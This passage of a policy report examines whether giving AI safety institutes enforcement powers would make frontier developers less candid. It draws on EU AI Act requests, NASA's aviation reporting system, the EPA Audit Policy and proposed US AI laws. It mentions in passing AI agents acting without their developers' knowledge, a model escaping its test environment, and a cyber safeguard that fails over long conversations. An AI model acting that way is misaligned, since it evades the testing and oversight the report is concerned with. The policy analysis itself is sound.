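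Virkkunen explained the second round to Portuguese journalists three days later. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is the clearest sign so far that the power to demand information does not guarantee that officials learn of problems before the press does.

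The companies were not necessarily hiding things. Virkkunen added that they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Hardwareluxx reported that Anthropic found its three earlier incidents only after reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. As with Dye's managers, an official cannot distinguish a company that has not noticed an incident from one that is concealing it.

By early December 2026 nobody had reported a formal evaluation under Article 92, a finding that a developer had broken the Act, or a fine. The AI Office had opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models. In November several campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They noted that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations,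 and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

Four months is too short to tell whether enforcement made developers more or less open. Contact continued before and after the August date, and no developer is known to have stopped talking to the AI Office. But outsiders don't know how much the companies volunteered in the previous year, and the summer's unusual incidents would have led officials to ask more questions under any rules. The first compelled evaluation should be more informative, because the developer will have to hand over the model, and its engineers will then have to decide how much to tell the testers about problems the testers have not yet found.

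## Aviation safety reports: moving collection away from the enforcer

The best-known evidence for the fear that enforcement stops people from reporting problems comes from American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine them or suspend their licences, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards to it. Within a year it had handed collection of the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots or controllers.

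### Why the FAA gave the reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

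The FAA opened its reporting programme the following April, and most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, gives two reasons. People were reluctant to confess to an agency that might punish them. They also remembered an earlier FAA study of near misses, and believed that the agency had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. The second reason has little to do with enforcement. The FAA runs air traffic control, so many reports would criticise the FAA itself, and the people filing them had reason to want another body to hold the evidence.

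NASA began collecting reports on 15 April 1976. The FAA's circular announcing the change, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), said that using a third party would "further ensure the anonymity of the reporter" and so increase the flow of information. A later FAA account, *NASA Reporting*, says more bluntly that the agency realised its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting a programme it ran. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an account from the NASA side, also stresses that NASA had no enforcement authority. The FAA was the enforcer, and its reasoning was very close to the silencing argument. The British government gave no such reason when it founded AISI.

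Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA, according to testimony to Congress that Eisenbraun cites. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records 1,464 reports in NASA's first three months, so the FAA had probably been getting around 50 a month. The FAA seems to have offered to waive penalties from the start, because Eisenbraun traces that decision to a 1975 circular. If so, the waiver alone cannot explain the rise. But in 1976 the pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the system to their members. Their support might have increased reporting whoever collected the reports, though they had refused to give it to the FAA.

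An older scheme suggests that immunity mattered too. In 1968 the FAA began collecting reports of near misses under a promise of immunity. Reports fell sharply after it withdrew the promise about a year later, and by 1971 it had abandoned the scheme.

### What happens to a report

Anyone may report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The current rules, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process.

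1. The reporter fills in a form on paper or online. Names and contact details go in a separate section, the identification strip.
2. Two NASA analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the reporter's name goes with it.
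3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask for more detail.
4. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved. It stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
5. NASA enters selected reports in a public database and destroys the originals. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert the FAA, or whoever else could fix it, without giving names.

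The telephone call makes the system more useful than an anonymous tip line. NASA briefly knows who the reporter is, so an analyst can ask about details the reporter thought too minor to write down.

The FAA gives people who file safety reports two protections. A federal regulation bars the agency from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. The FAA also promises not to seek reports from NASA, which collects them, and says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The regulation specifically names NASA as the recipient, instead of referring to any third party outside the FAA. NASA's Linda Connell told AOPA, a pilots' association, that this wording helped to build trust.

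The other protection is a waiver of penalties, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller. The agency may still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that they were unfit to hold the licence. The reporter must also have sent NASA a report within 10 days and have had no other violation in the previous five years.

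With only the use limit, a pilot would lose little by reporting but would gain nothing personally. The waiver can leave a pilot better off reporting than staying silent, because a pilot who files a report escapes the penalty if someone else tells the FAA about the same event.

### The fight over the waiver in 1979

The original waiver was more generous, and the FAA later regretted it. In spring 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced he would abolish the waiver but keep the reports anonymous. According to Eisenbraun, Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Bond also claimed the FAA already knew about most of the problems described in NASA's reports.

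John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed how much the reports had hurt enforcement. He wrote that in about 28 per cent of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA about a report within the 45 days the rules allowed. In another 40 per cent, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. In the remaining third, however, the FAA did give up a penalty in exchange for information.

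The president of the main airline pilots' union warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then let the FAA "build a case" from it. Bond's plan kept the use limit, which would have prevented the FAA from doing that. The pilots distrusted the FAA so much that they overlooked this protection. If an AI institute relied on a use limit, developers' lawyers could likewise distrust the institute too much to take the limit into account.

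The two sides compromised, and the FAA has since adjusted the terms again.

| | Waiver in 1976 | Waiver under the 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved in the incident | Only a person who files a report |
| Deadline | 5 days, or 15 if the person notified NASA within 5 | 10 days |
| Earlier violations | No bar | None in the previous five years |
| What the FAA can still do | Nothing, in most cases | Investigate and record a violation |

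Eisenbraun feared that a narrower waiver would reduce the number of reports or change their character. Report volumes do not support the first fear. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The NASA system survived a substantial cut in immunity, while the FAA's own near-miss scheme collapsed after losing immunity altogether. This is some evidence that reporters care who collects their reports as well as how much immunity they get, though the FAA scheme also lost more immunity.

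### Who reports now, and who acts

By April 2026 NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, and had received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. The number of people who choose to write to NASA is lower than these figures, because airlines and other organisations can forward copies of reports from their internal systems.

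Air traffic controllers filed 3 per cent of the February reports, compared with 44.5 per cent in the late 1970s. They now have a separate safety programme, and the FAA's waiver for people who report to NASA does not apply to controllers it covers. Controllers may be reporting to their own programme instead, because it protects them.

Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In March 2026, an airliner hit a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia Airport, and two pilots died. *'Please do something'*, a CNN investigation (Ellis and Hicken, 2026), found at least a dozen reports about the airport made to NASA in the two years before the crash. Several described near collisions after controllers had given inaccurate or conflicting instructions. NASA has no authority to correct a hazard itself.

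Like NASA, AISI cannot make anyone follow its advice. But NASA passes its warnings to an agency that can order changes, whereas AISI has no regulator of frontier models to turn to when a developer rejects its advice.

### Airline programmes with the regulator in the room

Airlines and other operators also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the FAA takes part directly. More than 500 organisations have signed agreements with the agency to run these programs, according to Air Facts. An employee reports to a panel with representatives from the FAA, the employer and the labour union. If the panel accepts the report by consensus, the FAA will generally take no action against the employee, and the panel will usually work out how to prevent a repeat, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If the panel rejects the report, the employee could face enforcement.

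The FAA's representative can therefore deny someone protection by refusing to agree. Air Facts warns pilots that these programmes may not protect them, and recommends the NASA system for greater certainty. But people still use them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* lists 2,079 reports to the foundation's programme for charter operators in 2025. This is evidence against a strong version of the silencing argument, that nobody volunteers bad news to a body that includes an enforcer. Having the union on the panel probably helps, because the FAA must justify a refusal to people it will deal with again on later reports.

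Candour is also hard to measure from the foundation's figures, because reports can fall either when an airline becomes safer or when its employees report less. The foundation treated a fall in reports in 2025 as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working. But according to AIN (2025), the foundation had cautioned in August of that year that a decline might simply mean fewer employees were taking part.

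Several US airlines suspended their reporting programmes in the 2000s because of disputes over discipline, mainly between pilots' unions and management, and later restored them. An airline can discipline a pilot whom the FAA has decided not to punish, so the FAA's promise is not enough to make reporting safe. An engineer at an AI developer who speaks frankly to an institute has a similar problem, because no official can promise that her employer won't discipline her.

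### A pilot's licence and a developer's launch

The FAA kept its enforcement powers throughout and continued to fine pilots and suspend their licences, though it gave up using what they told NASA and waived some penalties for people who had reported. The aviation record therefore supports separating the people who collect safety reports from the people who punish, but it doesn't support leaving an industry without an enforcer.

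The FAA's power to penalise pilots even gave them a reason to report, because reporting could earn them a waiver of the penalty. CAISI and AISI have no penalties to waive, so they can reward candour only with technical help.

A use limit would also protect a developer less than it protects a pilot. If a pilot reports that a confusing chart led the crew to fly too low, the FAA can correct the chart and the pilot keeps flying. But if a developer reports that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, an official with approval powers may have to delay the launch, even if the law forbids punishment.

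Removing names would protect a developer even less. In 1976 the aviation organisations insisted that NASA's database omit the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft, because they knew that such details could identify a company. Those omissions hide a good deal when hundreds of operators fly in American airspace, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. An official who read that an unnamed company's newest model had broken out of a test could identify the company in one or two guesses and confirm it by asking.

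A system like NASA's might work better for employees than for companies. A developer may have hundreds of technical staff, so an individual engineer would be easier to keep anonymous than her company. But if only four people had seen a test result, their managers could probably work out who had reported it.

People who report to NASA mostly describe errors that hurt nobody. The protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and the waiver excludes deliberate violations. So the system's success shows that people will admit small and medium-sized mistakes when they are protected. It is weak evidence that they would volunteer information about the most serious problems, which AI institutes most need to hear about.

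Pilots also have less chance than developers of keeping a mistake secret. Bond told Congress that observers or third parties had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has to assume that a controller or another crew noticed, and has good reason to file before they do. A developer's safeguard can fail in an internal test without anyone outside the company seeing it.

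## Environmental self-reporting by firms under inspection

Most reports to NASA come from individuals admitting their own mistakes. For companies, the best figures on self-reporting come from American environmental regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can inspect a factory and fine its owner, and since 1995 it has also offered lower fines to firms that report their own violations. Studies by economists and sociologists suggest that firms report more when inspectors are watching them, but most of what they report is minor.

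### How the Audit Policy works

In the early 1990s, several American companies audited their own plants and discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal pollution. They told the authorities, who might never have noticed otherwise, and the authorities fined them heavily. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) report in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that firms then demanded protection. By August 2001, 25 states had passed laws that kept a firm's environmental audits out of court, and most of them also gave immunity to firms that reported their own violations.

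The EPA thought such laws went much too far. In December 1995 it issued its own alternative, the Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. An EPA fine can have two parts. The agency sets the first according to the gravity of the violation and uses the second to recover whatever the firm gained by breaking the law, such as the money it saved by not buying a filter. Under the policy, a firm that meets nine conditions does not pay the first part, but the EPA can still recover the gain.

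To qualify, the firm must find the violation voluntarily, through a regular system of audits. It must report the violation within 21 days, without prompting from officials or someone suing it, and correct the problem within 60 days. It must also take steps to prevent a repeat and cooperate with the EPA. Repeated violations do not qualify, and neither do those that caused serious harm or may have presented an imminent danger, as National Law Review explains. A firm that meets every condition except regular auditing gets a 75 per cent reduction in the part of the penalty based on gravity.

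EPA's policy also offers two other incentives. The agency will not recommend criminal prosecution of firms that qualify, and it will not routinely ask for their audit reports. But the policy is only guidance to officials, so firms have no enforceable right to the penalty reduction. By contrast, a federal regulation backs part of the protection for pilots who report to NASA.

Nearly 28,000 facilities nevertheless disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to an EPA statement quoted by EHS Daily Advisor.

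### Whether inspections bring more confessions

In *Coerced Confessions: Self-Policing in the Shadow of the Regulator*, Short and Toffel (2008) compiled comprehensive data on use of the Audit Policy and tested whether disclosure by facilities was related to enforcement, legal protection, local community pressure and the facilities' own characteristics.

*Turning Themselves In*, the working paper behind the article, found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if officials had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. If enforcement generally discouraged companies from disclosing violations, these facilities should have been among the least willing to do so.

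The working paper also compared the two kinds of state law and found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that keeping audits out of court did. Firms may have cared more about avoiding penalties than about keeping their audits confidential. This is a reason to doubt that confidentiality alone would make AI developers much more open.

Inspections in the study were not assigned at random. Officials tend to inspect plants where they expect problems, and a plant with more violations has more to report, whether or not it was recently inspected. An inspection may also lead a firm to report only what it expects inspectors to find next. Such reports would be useful to the regulator but would show only limited candour.

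Stafford (2007), in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, found a similar pattern among facilities that handle hazardous waste. Frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations, and officials inspected them less after they did. A firm could therefore disclose a minor violation to reduce the chance that inspectors would find a serious one.

A 2006 comparison, however, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to use the Audit Policy. It compared the 551 companies that had used the policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with an equal number chosen at random from the thousands that the EPA had caught breaking the law. Because every company in the second group had already attracted enough official attention to be caught, the comparison would tend to hide any effect of that attention on disclosure. The result therefore weakens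 Short and Toffel's conclusion less than it first appears to.

Neither result supports the prediction that enforcement reduces reporting. They disagree about whether it increases reporting or makes no difference.

### What the firms confessed to

Pfaff and Sanchirico asked whether the violations firms disclosed were serious. They compared about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases between 1994 and 1999 with violations the EPA had pursued in the usual way. The EPA handled about 19,700 of the latter through its own administrative system and took another 1,622 to court.

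| | Audit Policy | Administrative cases | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Violations of the main rule against unauthorised discharges into water | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Average fine per violation, before any Audit Policy reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

More than nine in ten of the disclosed violations were failures to file, label or notify, and very few involved pollution. The telephone company GTE, for example, had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 of its sites. This produced 511 of the 600 violations that the EPA highlighted in a March 1998 newsletter.

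Reporting failures still made up more than 70 per cent of violations when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case. Three of the 137 cases supplied 1,493 of the violations, so a few enormous cases like GTE's could have distorted the original percentages. They used fines to measure severity because a missing report can occasionally be more dangerous than a small leak. The fines also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious, even among violations of the same law.

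Disclosure also revealed few serious violations in absolute terms. Based on Pfaff and Sanchirico's percentages, firms disclosed roughly 290 violations that were not about reporting, while the EPA's usual methods found nearly 14,000, not counting the many whose type the agency did not record.

The structure of the fines may explain much of this. Call the gravity part of a fine x, as a share of the whole, and the chance that the EPA will discover the violation by itself p. If the whole fine is F, a firm that reports pays F(1 − x), because the EPA waives only the gravity part. A firm that stays silent pays pF on average. It is therefore better off reporting when

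x > 1 − p.

Under this condition, the firm's decision depends on the share of the fine that the EPA can waive, so a larger fine would not persuade it to report. GTE had gained only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity part of the fine, which the EPA could waive, came to $2.38 million, or 98 per cent of the total. Reporting therefore made financial sense even if GTE thought it had only a 3 per cent chance of being caught. But if half of a factory's fine would recover what it saved by not buying expensive pollution controls, reporting would make financial sense only if the factory thought it had more than a 50 per cent chance of being caught.

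Pfaff and Sanchirico considered other explanations too. Some firms may have disclosed minor violations to distract officials from major ones. Missing paperwork may also be cheaper to find than a leak. A firm that admits to illegal emissions may also face lawsuits from the people it harmed, which the EPA cannot prevent. The data could not show which explanation was right.

The policy's exclusions might also discourage firms from reporting serious violations, since a firm whose violation caused serious harm cannot expect leniency. The EPA says it rejected applications on grounds of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020. One rejected application concerned a release that forced the surrounding area to evacuate, and another concerned an employee's death. The number might be low because the EPA applies the exclusion sparingly, or because firms with such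 violations seldom apply.

Pfaff and Sanchirico could not see audits that firms kept to themselves. A company may have found a serious leak, repaired it and told nobody, and they thought that might well count as a success for regulation. It would be less of a success in AI, because a developer that quietly repaired a dangerous weakness would leave other developers unaware of it, and their models might have the same weakness.

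### Whether firms that confessed then behaved better

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms which disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. These firms' later records should have looked poor if they had been using minor confessions to hide serious wrongdoing. Regulators meanwhile shifted their attention away from them, and Toffel and Short judged that the firms had earned the reduced scrutiny.

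An earlier version, Toffel and Short (2008), gives more detail on the design and a less encouraging result. It studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. On average, those that joined the Audit Policy had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence of this improvement was strong only among facilities with clean records. Regulators rewarded those facilities with what the paper calls an "inspection holiday", and did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the others.

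Toffel and Short attribute the result partly to the burden that disclosure places on a firm. Any company can adopt a code of conduct, so having one reveals little about the company. Admitting to a violation is more burdensome, and a badly run firm may be less willing to do it. A regulator can therefore learn something about a firm from its admission of even a trivial violation.

The study cannot establish that self-reporting made firms improve, because well-run firms may both self-report more and pollute less. Measured compliance is also unreliable when inspectors visit less often, since they will find fewer violations even if nothing has changed. The fall in toxic releases is less open to that objection. Later work on a different law found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous waste producers in Michigan.

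Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when facilities keep a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep it when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when the facilities had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's existing wish to behave well but cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

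The difference between watching firms and threatening them matters for AI institutes because a promise made to escape immediate punishment may last only as long as the threat, while regular inspection gives a company a continuing reason to follow through. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June 2026 are the less reliable kind, since it made them while officials were deciding whether to lift a ban on its best models. But the American study covered many industrial plants, and a single AI developer could easily behave differently.

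### Promises with no sanctions behind them

The American chemical industry's trade association took the opposite approach with Responsible Care, which it launched in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public reputation, according to Lenox's *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (2004). Member companies promised to improve their environmental performance. During the years covered by King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had no explicit sanctions for members that broke this promise.

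King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies in a sample of about 1,500 companies, allowing for differences in plant size and products, as Lenox told the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). They found no sign that membership sped up improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than companies that had never joined.

A dirty company had an obvious reason to join the programme, because it could benefit from the programme's good reputation while doing little. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* describes King's later view that successful programmes usually rely on an outside threat and third-party checks.

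This counts against trusting developers' promises just because they have signed them, but it is weaker evidence against the voluntary agreements with CAISI and AISI. The companies ran Responsible Care themselves, whereas the institutes employ their own testers and can see whether a promised model has arrived. King and Lenox also measured pollution rather than honesty, so their results do not show whether members hid more from regulators than other companies did.

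### What an AI institute could find without help

The firms Short and Toffel studied had good reason to think an inspector might catch them. An official can sample the river below a factory, or compare the factory's emissions with its permit, without relying on the company to reveal the problem. The thousands of pollution violations in the EPA's files show that officials often find problems this way.

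An AI institute can sometimes do the equivalent by testing a model itself. But it may miss a capability that appears only with particular tools or after long preparation, which the developer's staff may have discovered over months of use. Testing also can't reveal whether an earlier version of the model escaped from its test environment, or whether an engineer's warning went unanswered. To find that out, the institute would need the developer's records or someone willing to talk.

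The Audit Policy would therefore work badly if a government simply copied it for AI. Suppose officials have a 5 per cent chance of discovering an internal incident without help. By Pfaff and Sanchirico's formula, a developer would gain by reporting it only if officials could waive more than 95 per cent of what it stands to lose. Officials can waive a fine, but they often cannot waive the delay to a dangerous model. Developers would then report late paperwork but not the incidents that might stop a launch.

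The policy also forgives breaches of the law, and a dangerous capability is usually not a breach. A similar offer would make more sense for existing duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office. A developer that had wrongly decided not to file a report could then correct its mistake with little penalty.

There are too few frontier developers to repeat Short and Toffel's statistical analysis. But governments could adapt Pfaff and Sanchirico's approach and compare the seriousness of what developers report with that of the problems that testers, employees and journalists find. The European Commission has already learned of some incidents from the press. If those turned out to be more serious than the incidents in the companies' own reports, the number of incidents each developer reports in a year would be poor evidence of its candour.

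Newer research suggests that enforcement can also bring in information from a company's employees. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied press releases in which OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, announced action against an employer. After a release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15 per cent at nearby facilities in the same industry. The effect was stronger when the release highlighted OSHA's whistleblowing programme, and in counties where employees had better protection and OSHA did less monitoring. The additional tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

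The effect was stronger in places with less monitoring, which is encouraging for AI because officials can see little of what happens inside a company. But an engineer who reports a failed test is easier to identify than a factory worker who reports a missing guard rail, since hundreds of others may have walked past it. AISI also has no enforcement action to publicise, though the AI Office's first published penalty would show whether the same effect occurs among AI developers' staff.

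## Ways to give institutes powers, and what each would do to candour

A government that wanted to give its AI institute more authority could choose among five kinds of law. It could let the institute approve developers' safety protocols, or have it test models while a separate regulator decides how to respond. It could compel developers to grant access and punish only refusal. It could require reports but limit how officials may use them, or require private audits. None of these has applied to frontier developers for long enough to show how it affects their candour, so predictions are inferences from the economists' models, the institutes' record so far and older fields such as aviation.

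A hypothetical case makes the designs easier to compare. A developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. On 1 April, two of its engineers notice that a safeguard against cyberattacks fails when a user spreads a request over a very long conversation. Nobody outside the company knows, and fixing the safeguard properly might delay the launch.

### Approval of the developer's own protocol

If the institute had to approve safety protocols, it would learn things in this order:

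1. Months before the launch, the developer submits its protocol. The institute learns which dangers the company will test for and which results would stop a release.
2. The institute consents, refuses or asks for changes. The developer cannot launch without its consent.
3. The developer runs the tests and applies the protocol. The institute learns the results only if the protocol or the statute obliges the developer to send them.

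The engineers make their discovery after the second step. If the protocol requires a report whenever a safeguard fails in "realistic" use, the company's lawyers can argue that hardly anyone holds such long conversations. They have a strong reason to argue this, because a report might reopen the approval weeks before the launch. The institute would probably know a lot about the developer's plans and much less about what went wrong afterwards. Approving a document also would not give the institute access to the model, unless the statute added a right to test.

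Most published proposals for approval concern models, not protocols, and take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for "earnest consideration" of such a regime for frontier AI, but only after governments have taken several preparatory steps. It points out that the FDA has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. However, each of those devices has a stated purpose, and the FDA can assess whether it is safe for that purpose. In a 2024 paper on whether AI needs an FDA, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell defined approval regulation as required experiments tied to a licence. They thought it fitted frontier AI poorly for several reasons, including that the product is hard to define.

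A drug company needs the FDA's permission to begin a clinical trial, so officials know which trials exist and will notice if a result is missing. A dated list of planned tests in an AI protocol would help candour in the same way, but it would not cover problems found by accident, like the one the engineers in the example found.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed a milder rule for protocols. Developers would have to publish a protocol, follow it and certify each year that they had done so, with penalties for material misrepresentation, but nobody would have to approve it. Developers would still have some reason to write vaguely, because they would have to keep their promises, but they could safely show an institute a rough draft.

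### Compelled access with penalties only for refusal

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would compel access, but a developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the tests found. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill's text contains no such criteria.

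The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply the materials it needed on request, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and give the developer a formal report. It would also send Congress a recommendation on how to regulate advanced AI and update it every year. Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026, according to the copy of its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

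Under this bill, officials with the weights could find the April failure themselves if they thought to try long conversations. They could also ask about known weaknesses in the safeguards. If they asked on 1 April and the developer withheld the answer until the launch, the fine would be about $60 million, provided someone found out. If they never asked, the developer could stay silent without breaking the law. But it would lose little by telling them, because the department could not delay the launch. On these terms, developers would probably be about as open as they are with CAISI and AISI now.

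Two features of the bill might make them warier than that. It sets no limit on how the government may use what it learns. It also requires the department to use its findings to recommend licensing rules, and to develop options for controlling superintelligent AI, including "potential nationalization". A developer that volunteered an alarming result would be supplying evidence for a much harsher law. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, called the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation.

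The bill is also weak on timing and publication. It does not say how long before a launch the developer must hand over the model, so officials would have to ask early. The testing would be at least partly classified, and the bill does not require anyone to publish the results.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a federal law that would deal with both problems. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, within a period set by statute. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would then publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

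If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, concluded that the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. The deadline could also discourage candour, because a developer could use up CAISI's time by answering questions slowly. A law could prevent this by not counting the time CAISI spent waiting for answers.

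Compulsory publication would make disclosure a little less attractive to developers. If a developer told CAISI about the April failure, it would become public a few weeks later. That need not deter a developer that has fixed the problem, since both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publicise flaws that CAISI and AISI had helped them repair in 2025. The deterrent would be stronger if the developer could not fix the weakness before the launch.

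### A tester and a separate regulator

Separating testing from enforcement is meant to preserve the tester's good relations with developers while giving someone else the power to act. In the example, the engineers mention the long conversations to an AISI tester, who confirms the failure on 10 April. A separate regulator can postpone the launch, so the law has to settle whether the tester may tell the regulator about the failure.

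The main objection to separation is that if test results reach the regulator anyway, developers will treat the tester as the regulator, and if the results don't reach it, the regulator will have to make decisions without the best evidence in government.

The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper shows how hard it is to keep an institute separate from enforcement. It opposed making AISI a regulator and suggested modelling it on Britain's National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers. But it also recommended that AISI share relevant information with regulators, partly so that they could hold developers to account for breaking their safety commitments. A developer's lawyer would probably pay more attention to the information sharing than to AISI's lack of powers.

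One reply is that the tester could give the regulator its test results but keep its conversations with the developer's engineers private. The regulator would learn that the safeguard fails, but not that the engineers already knew. This would spare the engineers embarrassment, and perhaps the company a fine, but the regulator could still delay the launch. The tester tried long conversations with the model only because the engineers suggested it, so a wary developer would tell its engineers not to make such suggestions. Parliament could forbid the regulator to act on anything the tester discovered through a confidential hint, much as the FAA may not use information derived from a report to NASA to punish a pilot. But the regulator would then have to let the developer launch a model the government knew was unsafe. So this reply works best for weaknesses that competent testers would have found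 without help.

The law could instead define which findings the tester must pass on to the regulator. For example, AISI might have to report a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, but could keep lesser problems between itself and the developer. NASA does something similar when it forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's name attached. Under such a law, developers could speak freely about most problems, but they would have the least reason to be candid about the gravest ones. The regulator would still hear about any of those that the tester found independently.

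A third reply is that the regulator need not depend on the institute. Under one enforcement option in Anthropic's framework, a government agency would review developers' reports and the findings of independent evaluators. It could seek fines, or a ban on further releases, if those documents were missing, if an evaluator had too little time or access, or if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. One suggested safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The regulator would get its evidence from these documents, and an institute such as CAISI could advise developers without supplying information for enforcement.

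This would move much of the problem to the evaluators, since developers would have reason to be guarded with them. It might still do less harm to candour than an ordinary approval regime, because the test is whether the model is dangerous as deployed, with its safeguards working. A developer could admit that its model was very capable of cyberattacks without giving the agency grounds to act, if it could show that its safeguards held. The April failure would be more awkward to admit, because it concerns the safeguards themselves.

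Defenders of separation can also cite cases in which people kept sharing information that might reach someone with power. The American institute brought the National Security Agency and other federal bodies into its tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and OpenAI cooperated more closely with the institute the following year. Airline employees report their mistakes to panels that include the FAA. But the other agencies in the o1 tests had no authority to block the model's release, so those tests are weak evidence of what developers would tell a tester that reports to a regulator with that authority.

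Separation can also break down without any change in the law. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (TheZvi, 2026), welcomed OpenAI's proposal because CAISI is a civilian agency and would do most of its testing outside classified settings. He thought this would keep the tests from becoming a licensing regime. Trump's executive order classified the process, which in Ball's view raised the risk that the tests would become one in practice.

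This is a good objection to a law that merely creates two organisations. It is a weaker objection to a law that also specifies exactly what information they may share, but the legislature must still choose between protecting a confidential hint and acting on it.

### Protected reports and the CIRCIA example

The United States already has a law that combines compulsory reports with limits on their use, though it covers cyberattacks, not AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) helps companies defend their computer systems, and it had mostly relied on them to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts that Congress decided this was not enough after serious attacks on the software firm SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. In March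 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

The system will work roughly as follows once it takes effect:

1. A company in a critical sector, such as energy or health care, has 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA after it reasonably believes that one has occurred. It has 24 hours to report paying a ransom.
2. CISA can use the report to help the victim and warn other organisations. It also looks for patterns across sectors, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).
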